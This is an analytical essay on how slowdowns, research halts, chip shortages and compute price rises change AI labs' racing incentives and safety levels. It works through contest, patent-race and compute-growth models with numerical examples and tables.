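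Suppose first that a government will adopt the best system available on a fixed date, and capability measures how far a team can get by then. If every team works at half speed, two teams that would have reached 0.8 and 0.6 reach 0.4 and 0.3, so the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The range of possible capability, μ, falls from 1 to 0.5. If full precautions still subtract one point from a team's score, a team can now overcome more of a rival's advantage by giving them up.

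With two teams and *e* = 1, the published formulas then give a higher disaster probability in every information case. It rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if neither team knows any capability, and from 2/3 to 5/6 if each team knows its own capability or both teams know both. The teams' ranking is unchanged, but the more capable teams have less room to be careful. The calculation applies only to progress that teams have yet to make. Any part of the lead that already exists when the slowdown begins stays the same size.

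Suppose instead that the teams are racing to a fixed finish line. The leader is three months ahead, full precautions would take twelve months, and both teams know this. The lead equals 3/12 of a point, so at an enmity of 1 the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. If both teams work at half speed, the lead grows to six months. If full precautions still take twelve months, the leader then chooses 6/12, or 0.5, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the same slowdown would raise the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 1.

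If safety work also proceeds at half speed, however, full precautions take 24 months. The leader's safety level is then 6/24, the original 0.25.

These results point in opposite directions because halving everyone's speed halves the progress they make by a fixed date but doubles the time they need to reach a fixed finishing line. The lead therefore shrinks in the race to a date and grows in the race to a finishing line. In each example, the delay doesn't change how much progress or time a team gives up by taking full precautions. The outcome depends on whether the lead shrinks or grows relative to that sacrifice, measured in the same unit.

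This can be shown by letting full precautions lower a team's score by *k* points instead of one, so that the score is *c* − *ks*. Dividing every score by *k* keeps the teams in the same order and gives *c*/*k* − *s*. That is the original model with every capability divided by *k*, so all its formulas apply with μ/*k* and Δ/*k* in place of μ and Δ. If capability differences and the penalty for full precautions both halve, or both double, the safety levels stay the same. Bova and colleagues interpret μ in a similar way, as the difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

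The following disaster probabilities, calculated for two teams with *e* = 1 and an initial μ of 1, show what happens when a slowdown changes the ratio of capability differences to the cost of full precautions:

| What the teams know | Ratio halves | Ratio stays the same | Ratio doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both capabilities | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

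How much capability matters relative to risk-taking depends largely on the technology, so the best intervention Armstrong and colleagues could suggest was to direct research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. In their model, a slowdown would have the same kind of effect if it lengthened leads without making precautions take longer.

When states can only race or pause, as in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a smaller lead may not change what they do until it crosses a threshold. In that model, the range of disaster costs over which racing is the only stable outcome is widest when the two sides are nearly level, so a slowdown that narrowed the gap could push them into a race they would otherwise have avoided.

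### Whether safety work slows down too

Applying the ratio to a real slowdown would require knowing which precautions the teams were taking. A three-month trial with outside testers would still take three months during an electricity shortage, but safety experiments that run in the same data centres as capability work would take twice as long if those data centres had half the power.

In the example with the three-month lead, suppose that six of the twelve months of full precautions go to trials of fixed length and six to experiments that slow down. At half speed, the lead grows to six months and full precautions take 6 + 12 = 18 months, so the leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to 6/18, or about 0.33. Developers might also put capability work ahead of safety. If all safety work, including the trials, fell to a third of its speed while capability work fell to half, full precautions would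 take 36 months, and the leader's safety level would drop to about 0.17.

Luck adds a complication even when both kinds of work slow equally. In Emery-Xu and his co-authors' version, suppose that each extra month of lead still improves a team's odds by as much as before. At half speed every difference between the teams is twice as many months, so the race becomes twice as decisive. At maximum enmity, two evenly matched teams with *m* = 6 would cut their safety levels from 1/3 to 1/6. If lucky breakthroughs and unexpected dead ends also came at half the rate, a month would count for half as much and the safety levels would not change. (These figures apply the formula for evenly matched teams, *s* = 2/(*em*), with *m* equal to 6 and then 12.)

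So far the amount of work that full precautions require has stayed fixed. Jensen and colleagues consider a different possibility, that more capable systems are harder to make safe. Their players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a higher price for everyone reduces how much they buy. With identical players, they find that the higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

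θ > α/β.

Here α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If safety and performance respond equally, θ has to be above 1.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose that players halve the computing power they use for each purpose. With θ at 1.5, the odds that a player avoids causing a disaster rise by about 19 percent, because less capable systems are so much easier to make safe. With θ at 0.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent, because the loss of safety work matters more. (These percentages come from the formula for producing safety and hold the division of computing power fixed, whereas players in the full model can change it.)

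Jensen and his co-authors found the condition by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and they describe their claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. They had some evidence that performance and certain measures of safety improve steadily with computing power, but they did not estimate θ. Without an estimate of θ, the condition doesn't show whether an equal loss of computing power would make a real race safer.

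## When finishing dates enter the payoffs: contests and patent races

Economists' models of contests and patent races can include finishing dates directly, and they allow for luck, unlike the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

### From finishing dates to chances of winning

A *contest success function* is a rule that gives each competitor's probability of winning, based on everyone's efforts. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews the rules that economists use. A competitor's chance always rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals' efforts. In the most common rule, each competitor has a strength that depends on its effort, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. The original racing-to-the-precipice model uses an extreme rule, under which the highest score wins for certain.

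Gan applies a contest rule to the dates at which AI labs finish the same stretch of development. A lab that finishes after *T* months has a strength of exp(−κ*T*), so with two labs the first wins with probability

exp(−κ*T*₁)/[exp(−κ*T*₁) + exp(−κ*T*₂)].

This *logit rule* has the same form as the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for scores. The number κ plays the part of their decisiveness *m* and measures how much an early finish matters. In Gan's main example κ is 0.075 a month, so a head start of one month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a head start of a year multiplies them by about 2.5. (The odds are the lab's chance of winning divided by its rival's.)

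Under this rule the odds are exp[κ(*T*₂ − *T*₁)], which an equal shift in both dates leaves unchanged.

The older *ratio rule*, which the economist Gordon Tullock made popular, compares efforts by dividing one by the other. Jensen and colleagues use its simplest form, in which each competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. To apply the rule to dates, we can measure effort by speed, which is 1/*T* for a lab that finishes after *T* months. The first lab's odds of beating the second are then *T*₂/*T*₁.

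Suppose that one lab would finish in 12 months and its rival in 18. The following odds for the leader, calculated from the two rules, show how they respond to a date shift and to a proportional slowdown:

| Event | Finishing dates (months) | Logit odds (κ = 0.075) | Ratio odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 12 and 18 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Date shift of 12 months | 24 and 30 | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| Half speed | 24 and 36 | 2.46 | 1.50 |

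The date shift doesn't change the logit odds, but it brings the ratio odds closer to even. Halving everyone's speed instead moves the logit odds further in the leader's favour and leaves the ratio odds the same.

How much a lab gains by hurrying matters more for its behaviour. If two labs are level, saving one month raises a lab's chance of winning by about κ/4 under the logit rule. That is 1.9 percentage points at κ = 0.075, whether the labs are one year from the finish or ten. Under the ratio rule, the gain is about 1/(4*T*) when both labs are *T* months from the finish, which is 2.1 points at 12 months and 1.0 point at 24. Delaying both labs from 12 months to 24 therefore halves the gain from hurrying under the ratio rule and doesn't change it under the logit rule.

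The odds under the ratio rule also depend on when the count starts. If the two labs in the table had already worked for four years and the rule counted those years too, the leader's odds would be 66/60, or 1.10, and the shift would lower them only to 1.08. The logit rule gives the same odds whenever the count starts.

### Which rule suits a race between AI labs

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both rules from general properties that a contest might have. Both assume that the contest between any two competitors doesn't depend on what a third one does. The ratio rule also assumes that multiplying every competitor's effort by the same number leaves their chances unchanged, while the logit rule assumes this about adding the same amount to every effort. A modeller who applies the logit rule to finishing dates has therefore already assumed that delaying every competitor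 equally doesn't change their chances. Other rules are possible, and *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of them that satisfies a mixture of the two properties.

One way to choose between them is to ask how luck affects performance. Jia and colleagues explain that the logit rule results when luck adds to a competitor's performance or subtracts from it, and follows a particular distribution. If luck follows the normal distribution instead, the exact chances of winning differ, but they still depend only on the difference between efforts. The ratio rule results when luck multiplies performance, again with a suitable distribution.

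Bad luck could delay a research project by a fixed amount, such as three months, or by a share of its length, such as 25 percent. Overruns seem likely to grow with the length of a project, which favours the ratio rule. Even then, a halt need not make the race closer. If all work stops for exactly 12 months, every lab finishes 12 months later and the same lab finishes first, so the odds of finishing first in the example stay at 1.5. They would fall towards 1.25 only if the extra year were as unpredictable as the rest of the project, for instance because a new law gave every lab another year of difficult work.

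In Gan's model, however, the probability is that of winning commercial leadership, which doesn't always go to the first lab to finish. Customers might switch to a later system, so the choice of rule depends partly on how the market rewards a head start. Under the ratio rule, a lab that finishes in one week against a rival's two weeks has the same odds as a lab that finishes in one year against a rival's two years. That is hard to believe if most customers would take longer than a week to choose a supplier. Under the logit rule, a six-month lead is worth the same now as it would be five years from now. This could also be wrong, for example if customers signed long contracts with their existing suppliers during a halt, but that would be a change in the market, which the model would represent as a change in κ.

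In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) compared the two rules for conflicts in general, often using military examples. He expected the ratio rule to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference rule (his name for the logit rule) suited conflicts where the weaker side has refuges, information is imperfect and the winner becomes tired or distracted. The AI market looks more like the second kind of conflict, because customers can't easily compare systems and some will stay with a slower supplier whose products they already use.

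One of Hirshleifer's main arguments for the difference rule doesn't apply to finishing dates. He objected that under the ratio rule a side that makes no effort loses everything, although a country that surrenders usually keeps something. A lab that does no research never finishes, so when the rules use finishing dates instead of effort, both give it zero chance of winning.

On balance, the logit rule seems the better description of a complete halt, and the ratio rule might suit a delay that adds uncertain work for every lab. None of these sources tests either rule on AI labs.

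### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Gan uses the logit rule to work out when a lab would choose to slow down. Each of *N* labs decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and a smaller share means a later finish. The share devoted to safety research is fixed, so the only precaution a lab can choose is to go more slowly. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Otherwise, every lab keeps an ordinary business worth *B*, and the winner also receives a prize. The main example has three labs and a prize worth 3*B*.

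Suppose the labs are level and one considers finishing a month later. Gan defines the *value of a month*, *V*, as the amount by which the total hazard over the race would fall if every lab took one more month. Each lab's own development accounts for 1/*N* of the hazard, so a lab that slows down alone lowers the total by only *V*/*N*.

The delay reduces the value of the lab's expected payoff in two ways. The lab receives its payoff a month later, which makes it worth 0.25 percent less at a discount rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month. Its chance of winning also falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. With a prize of 3*B*, this lowers its expected payoff by 0.05*B*, or 2.5 percent of the original 2*B*. In general, this second proportional loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the labs' total payoff, here 3*B* out of 6*B*, or 0.5.

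The lab accepts the extra month if the fall in hazard is at least as large as the two losses together:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, *Nr* is 0.75 percent and the contest term is 7.5 percent, so a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least 8.3 percent. A common rule that delayed every lab together would be worthwhile at 0.25 percent, because no lab would lose ground and the whole fall in hazard would be counted. *Nr* is 0.5 percentage points higher than that because a lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard it could remove.

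The right-hand side contains no finishing date, so shifting the date by three months or three years leaves that side at 8.3 percent. A lab is therefore no more willing to slow down than before.

The value of a month on the left could still change, because it depends on the growth of computing power and on what safety researchers have learned. If both also stop during the halt, each choice of research share leads to the same sequence of dangers as before, only later, and *V* stays the same. Existing systems might add some risk while they remain in use during the halt, but they would add the same amount whatever the labs chose to do afterwards. The labs would therefore return to the same research share. (This application to a halt follows from Gan's formulas and isn't in the paper.)

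With the ratio rule in place of the logit rule, the contest term would shrink as the finish moved away. If we set the ratio rule's strength so that it also gives a threshold of 8.3 percent when the labs are 18 months from the finish, as in Gan's example, a 12-month date shift would lower the threshold to about 5.3 percent. The threshold would fall further as the labs slowed down in response. Gan's results show that a somewhat larger drop has a large effect. When Gan halves κ, which lowers the threshold to 4.5 percent, the labs cut their research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Whether a date shift makes this race safer could therefore depend heavily on the contest rule.

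The 8.3 percent threshold is calibrated rather than measured. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses κ to produce that share. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same procedure gives a threshold of 1.7 percent. By the paper's formulas, a year's head start would then multiply a lab's odds by about 1.12 instead of 2.5. If the race would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed research share. A date shift would still leave the threshold unchanged for any value of κ.

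### Discounting and the timing of costs

In Gan's model, the discount rate applies to a lab's whole payoff, so a 12-month delay multiplies every payoff by about 0.97. As in the two-country model, discounting alone doesn't change which choice is best.

This holds only if the shift postpones the downside of hurrying as well as the prize. In many AI race models it does so automatically, because the downside is a greater chance of disaster, and a team loses nothing until the disaster happens. But the shift may not postpone a payment of money. Suppose that two evenly matched labs compete for a prize of 100, with κ at 0.075 and a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and one of them can pay to finish a month sooner. Finishing sooner would raise its chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points, worth about 1.9, and bring forward an expected payoff of 50, worth another 0.1. The total gain is worth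 2.0 at the finish, or 1.94 today if the finish is 12 months away.

A lab that had to pay 1.90 today for the month would accept. If a date shift moved the finish to 24 months away but the lab still had to pay today, the month would be worth only 1.88 and the lab would refuse. If the shift postponed the payment too, the payment would cost only 1.84 in today's money and the lab would accept. Postponing the payment changes the decision here only because the price is so close to the benefit.

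A delay could also reduce some payoffs more than others. If a long halt made commercial leadership less valuable while the labs' ordinary businesses kept their value, the prize would make up a smaller part of what was at stake. Halving the prize in Gan's example, with κ unchanged, lowers π from 0.5 to 0.33 and the threshold for accepting another month from 8.3 to about 5.8 percent. The labs would then slow down, but the cause would be the smaller prize.

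Discounting has even less effect in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms earn profits throughout the race. In one example by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm's profit grows at rate β as its own technology advances, and a logit rule with sensitivity γ divides the market. When the two firms are level, a small advance by one raises its profit at rate β + γ/2 at every stage. If the firms can see each other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard of a further advance reaches that rate.

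With β at 0.3 and γ at 1, the rate is 0.8. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each unit of technology, it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. The discount rate doesn't enter the calculation because it changes the gain from advancing and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion. A halt imposed from outside would not change that 3.5-unit limit.

### Patent races without memory

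In a *memoryless* patent race, a firm that has worked for a year without success is no closer to a discovery than it was on the first day. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, is an early model of this kind. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and the payment buys a constant rate of discovery, *h*. A rate of 0.05 a month means a chance of about 5 percent in each month. In the form that Jia and colleagues give for such races, the firm's expected payoff is

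*Wh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*,

where *W* is the prize, *a* is the rivals' combined rate of discovery, *r* is the discount rate and *x* is the firm's payment.

These races have no safety level and no disasters, but they show how an equal delay affects the reward for speed. After a complete halt, every firm resumes at its old rate, so its chance of finishing first is the same as before. Two labs that would need 12 and 18 months on average have rates of 1/12 and 1/18 a month, so the faster lab's odds of finishing first are 1.5 to 1 both before and after the halt. These odds are the ratio of the labs' discovery rates. A halt doesn't change those rates, so this rule gives a different answer from the ratio rule for dates.

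A proportional slowdown does alter them. Suppose that every firm works at a fraction *k* of its former speed, so that *k* = 0.5 means half speed. (Neither the original model nor the later versions below study this case, so the results for slowdowns are calculations from their formulas.) Each rate is now multiplied by *k*, and the first part of the payoff becomes

*Wkh*/(*ka* + *kh* + *r*) = *Wh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*/*k*).

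The right-hand side is the original formula with *r*/*k* in place of *r*. For a firm that has paid for its research in advance, working at half speed is equivalent to doubling the discount rate.

A shared slowdown usually has little effect on a firm's choices. If two firms each have a finishing rate of 0.05 a month and a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, halving both finishing rates lowers the benefit of a small extra payment for research by only about 0.2 percent. If the firms didn't discount the future, the slowdown would have no effect, because each firm would care only about who finished first.

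If a firm can also go faster by taking a greater risk of disaster, and a disaster or a rival's victory leaves it with nothing, the slowdown makes it very slightly more willing to take risks, though less willing to pay in advance. A 1 percent increase in its rate raises the discounted value of its chance of winning by 0.51 percent at full speed and 0.52 percent at half speed. The slowdown makes the prize worth less today, so the firm will pay less for a chance at it. But the value the firm would lose in a disaster falls in the same proportion. The only remaining effect on its willingness to take risks is its greater impatience, which makes going faster slightly more attractive.

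The effect grows if the delay leaves out a competitor. If a rival outside the delay has a constant rate of discovery, that rate has the same effect in the formula as the discount rate. With a rate of 0.02 a month and negligible discounting, halving the two firms' speed lowers each one's chance of winning from 42 to 36 percent. A 1 percent increase in one firm's speed is then worth 0.64 percent of the value of that chance, up from 0.58 percent, so both firms have a stronger reason to cut precautions.

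### When research costs continue every month

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed Loury's assumption about costs. Their firms pay *x* in every month until someone makes the discovery, as well as a fixed cost *F* at the start. The expected profit is then

(*Wh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *F*.

This change was enough to reverse one of Loury's results. In Lee and Wilde's version, stronger rivalry makes a firm invest more. It also makes a slowdown more important. At a fraction *k* of the former speed, the formula becomes

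(*Wh* − *x*/*k*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*/*k*) − *F*.

The discount rate again rises to *r*/*k*, and the running cost rises to *x*/*k*. At half speed, a firm needs two months to make the progress it used to make in one, so it pays the monthly running cost twice.

For example, suppose that the prize is 100, there is no discounting, and a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its rate of discovery. Two competing firms might then each spend 1.67 a month and have a discovery rate of 0.05 a month, so that the first discovery takes 10 months on average. If a delay halves their speed and they keep spending the same amount, the average wait rises to 20 months. But research now returns less for the same spending, so in the new equilibrium each firm responds by cutting its spending to 0.42 a month, which raises the average wait to 40 months.

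Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean more care, though. Suppose a winning system has an 80 percent chance of working safely and the firms can't reduce their monthly bills, perhaps because of long data centre leases. At full speed, a firm that increases its rate by 1 percent raises its expected payoff by 0.28. At half speed the gain is 0.37, because finishing sooner saves it more in bills. The firm loses the same expected payoff at either speed by making its system slightly less safe, so at half speed it has a stronger reason to cut corners. If both firms can reduce their spending to the new equilibrium, the gain returns to 0.28 and the extra incentive disappears.

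Running costs may fall during a delay. If an electricity shortage idled half of a lab's chips, the lab would save on power but still have to pay its staff. If all its costs fell in proportion to its speed, the running cost in the formula would stay at *x*, and only the discount rate would change.

Patent race models can also include the knowledge that real projects accumulate. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a firm's rate of discovery depends on the total time it has spent on research. If both firms would make a loss by staying in the race until one succeeded, even the smallest head start keeps the follower out.

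A uniform slowdown could create that situation. Suppose each firm can't succeed in its first 12 months of work and then succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a month. The prize is 100, the running cost is 1.5 a month for each firm, and there is no discounting. If two firms both stay in the race, each expects a profit of about 17. At half speed, with the same monthly costs, each would expect a loss of 16, while a firm on its own would still expect a profit of 4. A firm that was slightly behind would therefore drop out, leaving the leader without a rival.

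## When the delay comes from a shortage of computing power

An equal shortage of AI chips can delay some labs by more months than others. We can use Gan's equation for research speed to calculate how much time each lab loses and how the leader's advantage changes.

### From chips to finishing dates

In Gan's model of competing labs, a lab's capability *F* rises at the speed

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *K* is the lab's stock of computing power and *x* is the share of it that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. The factor φ(*F*) measures how much the lab's own models help with the research, and it grows tenfold over the period that Gan studies. That period begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work.

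At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, the period takes 18 months. This figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers it only as an example and stresses how uncertain the speed is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that compute doubles every six months. Gan treats this as a fast case and says it roughly matches the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute, it then doubles every twelve months, not counting any help from better models.

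Dividing Gan's equation by φ(*F*) leaves only compute on the right-hand side. The journey from one capability to another therefore takes a fixed amount of research, whenever a lab does it. We can measure that amount in units, where one unit is a month's research at the starting stock of compute. If *g* is the factor by which research speed has grown since the start, a lab has by then completed

(12/ln 2) × (*g* − 1) = 17.31 × (*g* − 1)

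units, and 12 × log₂ *g* months have passed. After 18 months *g* is 2.83, so the whole period takes 31.65 units.

Suppose the follower is at the start of this period and needs all 31.65 units, while the leader needs only 20. They have equal compute, devote the same share of it to research, and learn nothing from each other. The finishing times below are calculations from Gan's equation, and only the 18-month figure appears in the papers. Without any disturbance, the leader finishes when *g* = 1 + 20/17.31 = 2.155, after 13.3 months, and the follower finishes after 18.0 months.

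### A chip shortage and a research halt

In a 12-month compute freeze, both labs keep working at their starting speed and complete 12 units each. This leaves the leader with 8 units to do and the follower with 19.65. If compute then resumes growing from its pre-freeze level, the leader has to reach *g* = 1 + 8/17.31 = 1.462, which takes another 6.6 months, and the follower has to reach *g* = 2.135, which takes another 13.1 months.

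During a 12-month halt to research, neither lab completes any work, but chips keep arriving. After a year each lab has four times its original compute and works twice as fast, so the 17.31 in the formula becomes 34.62. The leader now needs *g* = 1 + 20/34.62 = 1.578, which it reaches 7.9 months after the halt ends. The follower needs *g* = 1.914, which it reaches after 11.2 months.

The last column below applies the logit rule for contests between labs, with Gan's sensitivity of 0.075 a month. (The gaps come from unrounded dates.)

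| Event | Leader finishes (months) | Follower finishes (months) | Gap (months) | Leader's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 18.0 | 4.7 | 1.42 |
| Chips frozen, research continues | 18.6 | 25.1 | 6.6 | 1.64 |
| Research halted, chips accumulate | 19.9 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 1.29 |
| Both stop | 25.3 | 30.0 | 4.7 | 1.42 |

The gap is the time the follower takes to complete its last 11.65 units of work after the leader has finished. Without a disturbance, it averages 2.5 units a month. After the chip freeze, it has fewer chips than it would have had and averages only 1.8, so the gap is longer. After the research halt, it has a much larger stock of chips and averages 3.5, so the gap is shorter. The two labs lose the same number of months only when research and chip growth both stop.

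With two labs, the freeze raises the leader's chance of winning from 59 to 62 percent, while the halt lowers it to 56 percent. Under the ratio rule, which compares finishing dates by division, the halt also lowers the leader's odds, from 1.35 to 1.17, but the freeze leaves them unchanged.

How long either event delays a lab depends on the work it has left:

| Research left (units) | Finish without delay (months) | Delay from the freeze (months) | Delay from the halt (months) |
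|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 31.65 | 18.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 43.8 | 11.0 | 1.3 |

The freeze delays a lab longer if it has more work left, while the halt delays it less. The halt only slightly delays a lab with years of work left, because the lab later makes up most of the lost time with the chips that arrived during the halt.

A regulator could turn the halt into a date shift by limiting capability research afterwards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a lab starting a year late can follow its original path exactly by using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The lab has four times the compute by then, so an eighth is as many chips as half was before. Both labs would then finish twelve months late, and the gap between them would still be 4.7 months.

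The freeze shortens the lead instead if the missing chips arrive later. If the factories reopen after a year and immediately deliver everything the labs would have received, the leader finishes at 15.6 months and the follower at 19.8, so the lead shrinks to 4.2 months. The freeze lengthened the lead in the earlier case only because the labs never recovered the lost growth.

Labs might also stop accumulating chips during a long halt, since they have less reason to buy chips they can't use for research. This seems unlikely over a single year. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic reports that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. A halt also might not stop all progress. The AI Futures Project warns that companies under a pause could generate data for later training runs and that their staff would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

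### What a longer or shorter lead does to precautions

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, a change in the lead matters if precautions take a fixed number of months. Suppose again that full precautions take twelve months, and that both labs know their relative positions and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is then its lead in months divided by twelve. After the freeze, this level rises from 0.39 to 0.55 and the probability of disaster falls from 61 percent to 45 percent. After the halt, the safety level instead falls to 0.28 and the probability of disaster rises to 72 percent.

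On these assumptions the chip shortage makes the race safer and the research halt makes it more dangerous. (The calculation for the halt leaves out anything that safety researchers learn during the year, which could outweigh the shorter lead.)

The logit contest gives a much weaker result. In all three cases, hurrying to finish one month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.8 percentage points, because a lead of three to seven months is still small compared with the role of luck.

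### If the labs differ or copy each other

The pattern still holds but is weaker if compute doubles every year instead of every six months. The gap would then be 6.7 months without a disturbance, 8.4 after the freeze and 5.4 after the halt.

These effects can also occur when the two labs have compute stocks of different sizes. If the follower had twice the leader's compute throughout, it would trail by 1.1 months without a disturbance, 1.6 months after the freeze and 0.7 months after the halt.

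Differences in growth rates matter more. Suppose the follower starts with as much compute as the leader but has signed contracts that double its compute every three months. Without a shortage, both labs finish after about 13.3 months. If neither lab receives any chips for a year, the follower loses its main advantage and finishes 3.7 months behind the leader, even if its faster growth resumes afterwards. An equal shortage therefore helps the lab that was relying less on new chips.

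Copying could remove a shortage's effect on the lead, measured in months. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month by copying the leader, regardless of the follower's chips. If a follower progresses only by copying and the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles where 0.106 times the gap equals *v*, which is a gap of *v*/0.106. Dividing that gap by *v* gives the follower's lag, 1/0.106 or about 9.4 months, whatever the leader's speed. A shortage that slowed the leader would therefore shrink the capability gap, but the lag would eventually return to about 9.4 months. Real followers also do some research of their own, so they would fall between this case and the one in the table.

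The AI Futures Project expects copying to matter in practice. It favors slowing American companies partly because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal.

### If progress depends on the growth of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different relationship between chips and progress. They measure progress by the *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithm quality, and improving the algorithms requires experiments that also use compute. Since compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving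 the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

They illustrate this with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the earlier trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed longer because AI reaches the earlier ones mostly while compute is still growing quickly.

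The choice of model makes a large difference for two labs that are 13.3 and 18.0 months from the same milestone. (These comparisons are calculations, too.) If the growth rate of compute halves permanently, both times double under the proportional rule, and the gap widens from 4.7 to 9.4 months. Under Gan's equation, the labs finish after 15.8 and 22.5 months, a gap of 6.7 months. In a 12-month freeze the growth rate is zero, so under the proportional rule both labs stop for a year and then continue as before. This is a date shift, so the gap stays at 4.7 months.

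The models differ on whether a lab can keep making progress with the chips it already has. In Gan's equation, a constant stock of chips produces steady progress, which speeds up as models improve. Under the proportional rule, progress requires a growing stock. But that rule describes growth after it has settled at a new rate, and Whitfill and colleagues ignore the months it takes to settle. Labs would still find better algorithms early in a freeze, so the rule probably exaggerates the effect of a short freeze.

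Whitfill and his co-authors tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the training compute differs. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as their model predicts, but they don't regard evidence from only two families as decisive. The test also can't settle the disagreement with Gan, because it measures the effect of compute when algorithms stay fixed, while the effect of a freeze depends on how much algorithms improve when compute stays fixed.

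Their model also excludes a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems speed up their own development without extra chips, and they say it applies only until such a process begins. The period Gan models starts when AI can already automate software engineering, which is when this exclusion is hardest to defend. Gan's equation therefore seems the better guide to a shortage late in the race.

### A price rise instead of a freeze

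A shortage may raise the price of computing power without stopping deliveries. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a price rise for everyone makes identical players safer if and only if θ > α/β. The reason lies in how compute produces performance and safety. If a player spends *X*ₚ units of compute on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, then

performance = *B* × *X*ₚᵝ,

odds of causing no disaster = *A* × *X*ₛᵅ / performanceᶿ.

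*A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is. As before, α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to keep a better system safe. At θ = 1, a player that doubles its performance without doing more safety work halves its odds of avoiding a disaster.

The players compete for a prize under the ratio rule. A disaster cancels the prize and may also impose an extra loss on everyone. Any player can cause a disaster in the main version, while only the winner can in an alternative version. The result for a price rise common to all players is the same in both.

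Suppose that a higher price makes every player multiply both kinds of purchase by *k*, where *k* is less than 1. Performance changes by a factor of *k*ᵝ, and the odds of safety change by a factor of *k*ᵅ⁻ᶿᵝ. The odds improve if the exponent α − θβ is negative, which is the same condition. Players can also change how they divide their compute, so this argument alone doesn't prove the result. (Jensen and his co-authors state the condition almost the other way round in their introduction, but their formal claim and its explanation agree with each other.)

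We can check the boundary case, where θ is exactly α/β, by hand. When two identical players are in equilibrium, each kind of purchase equals 1 divided by the price, times terms that depend only on the players' odds of safety. At this value of θ, the price cancels out of the formula for those odds, so a price rise changes how much the players buy but not how safe they are.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose that a disaster costs the players only the prize. Choose *A* so that each player initially has an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster, which makes the overall probability of disaster 36 percent. The following effects of doubling the price come from solving the model's equilibrium conditions:

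| θ | Share of compute spent on safety, before and after | Probability of disaster, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% and 36% | 36% and 39% |
| 1.0 | 40% and 40% | 36% and 36% |
| 1.5 | 50% and 46% | 36% and 34% |

In every row the players buy about half as much compute as before. At θ = 0.5 they devote a larger share of it to safety, but total safety work still falls and the race becomes more dangerous. At θ = 1.5 they devote a smaller share to safety, but the race becomes safer because their less capable systems are much easier to control. A regulator who looked only at the share of compute going to safety would be wrong in both cases about whether the race had become safer.

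Doubling the price produces only small changes. Jensen and his co-authors cite an experiment in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. This gives some support for treating α and β as equal but provides little evidence about θ.

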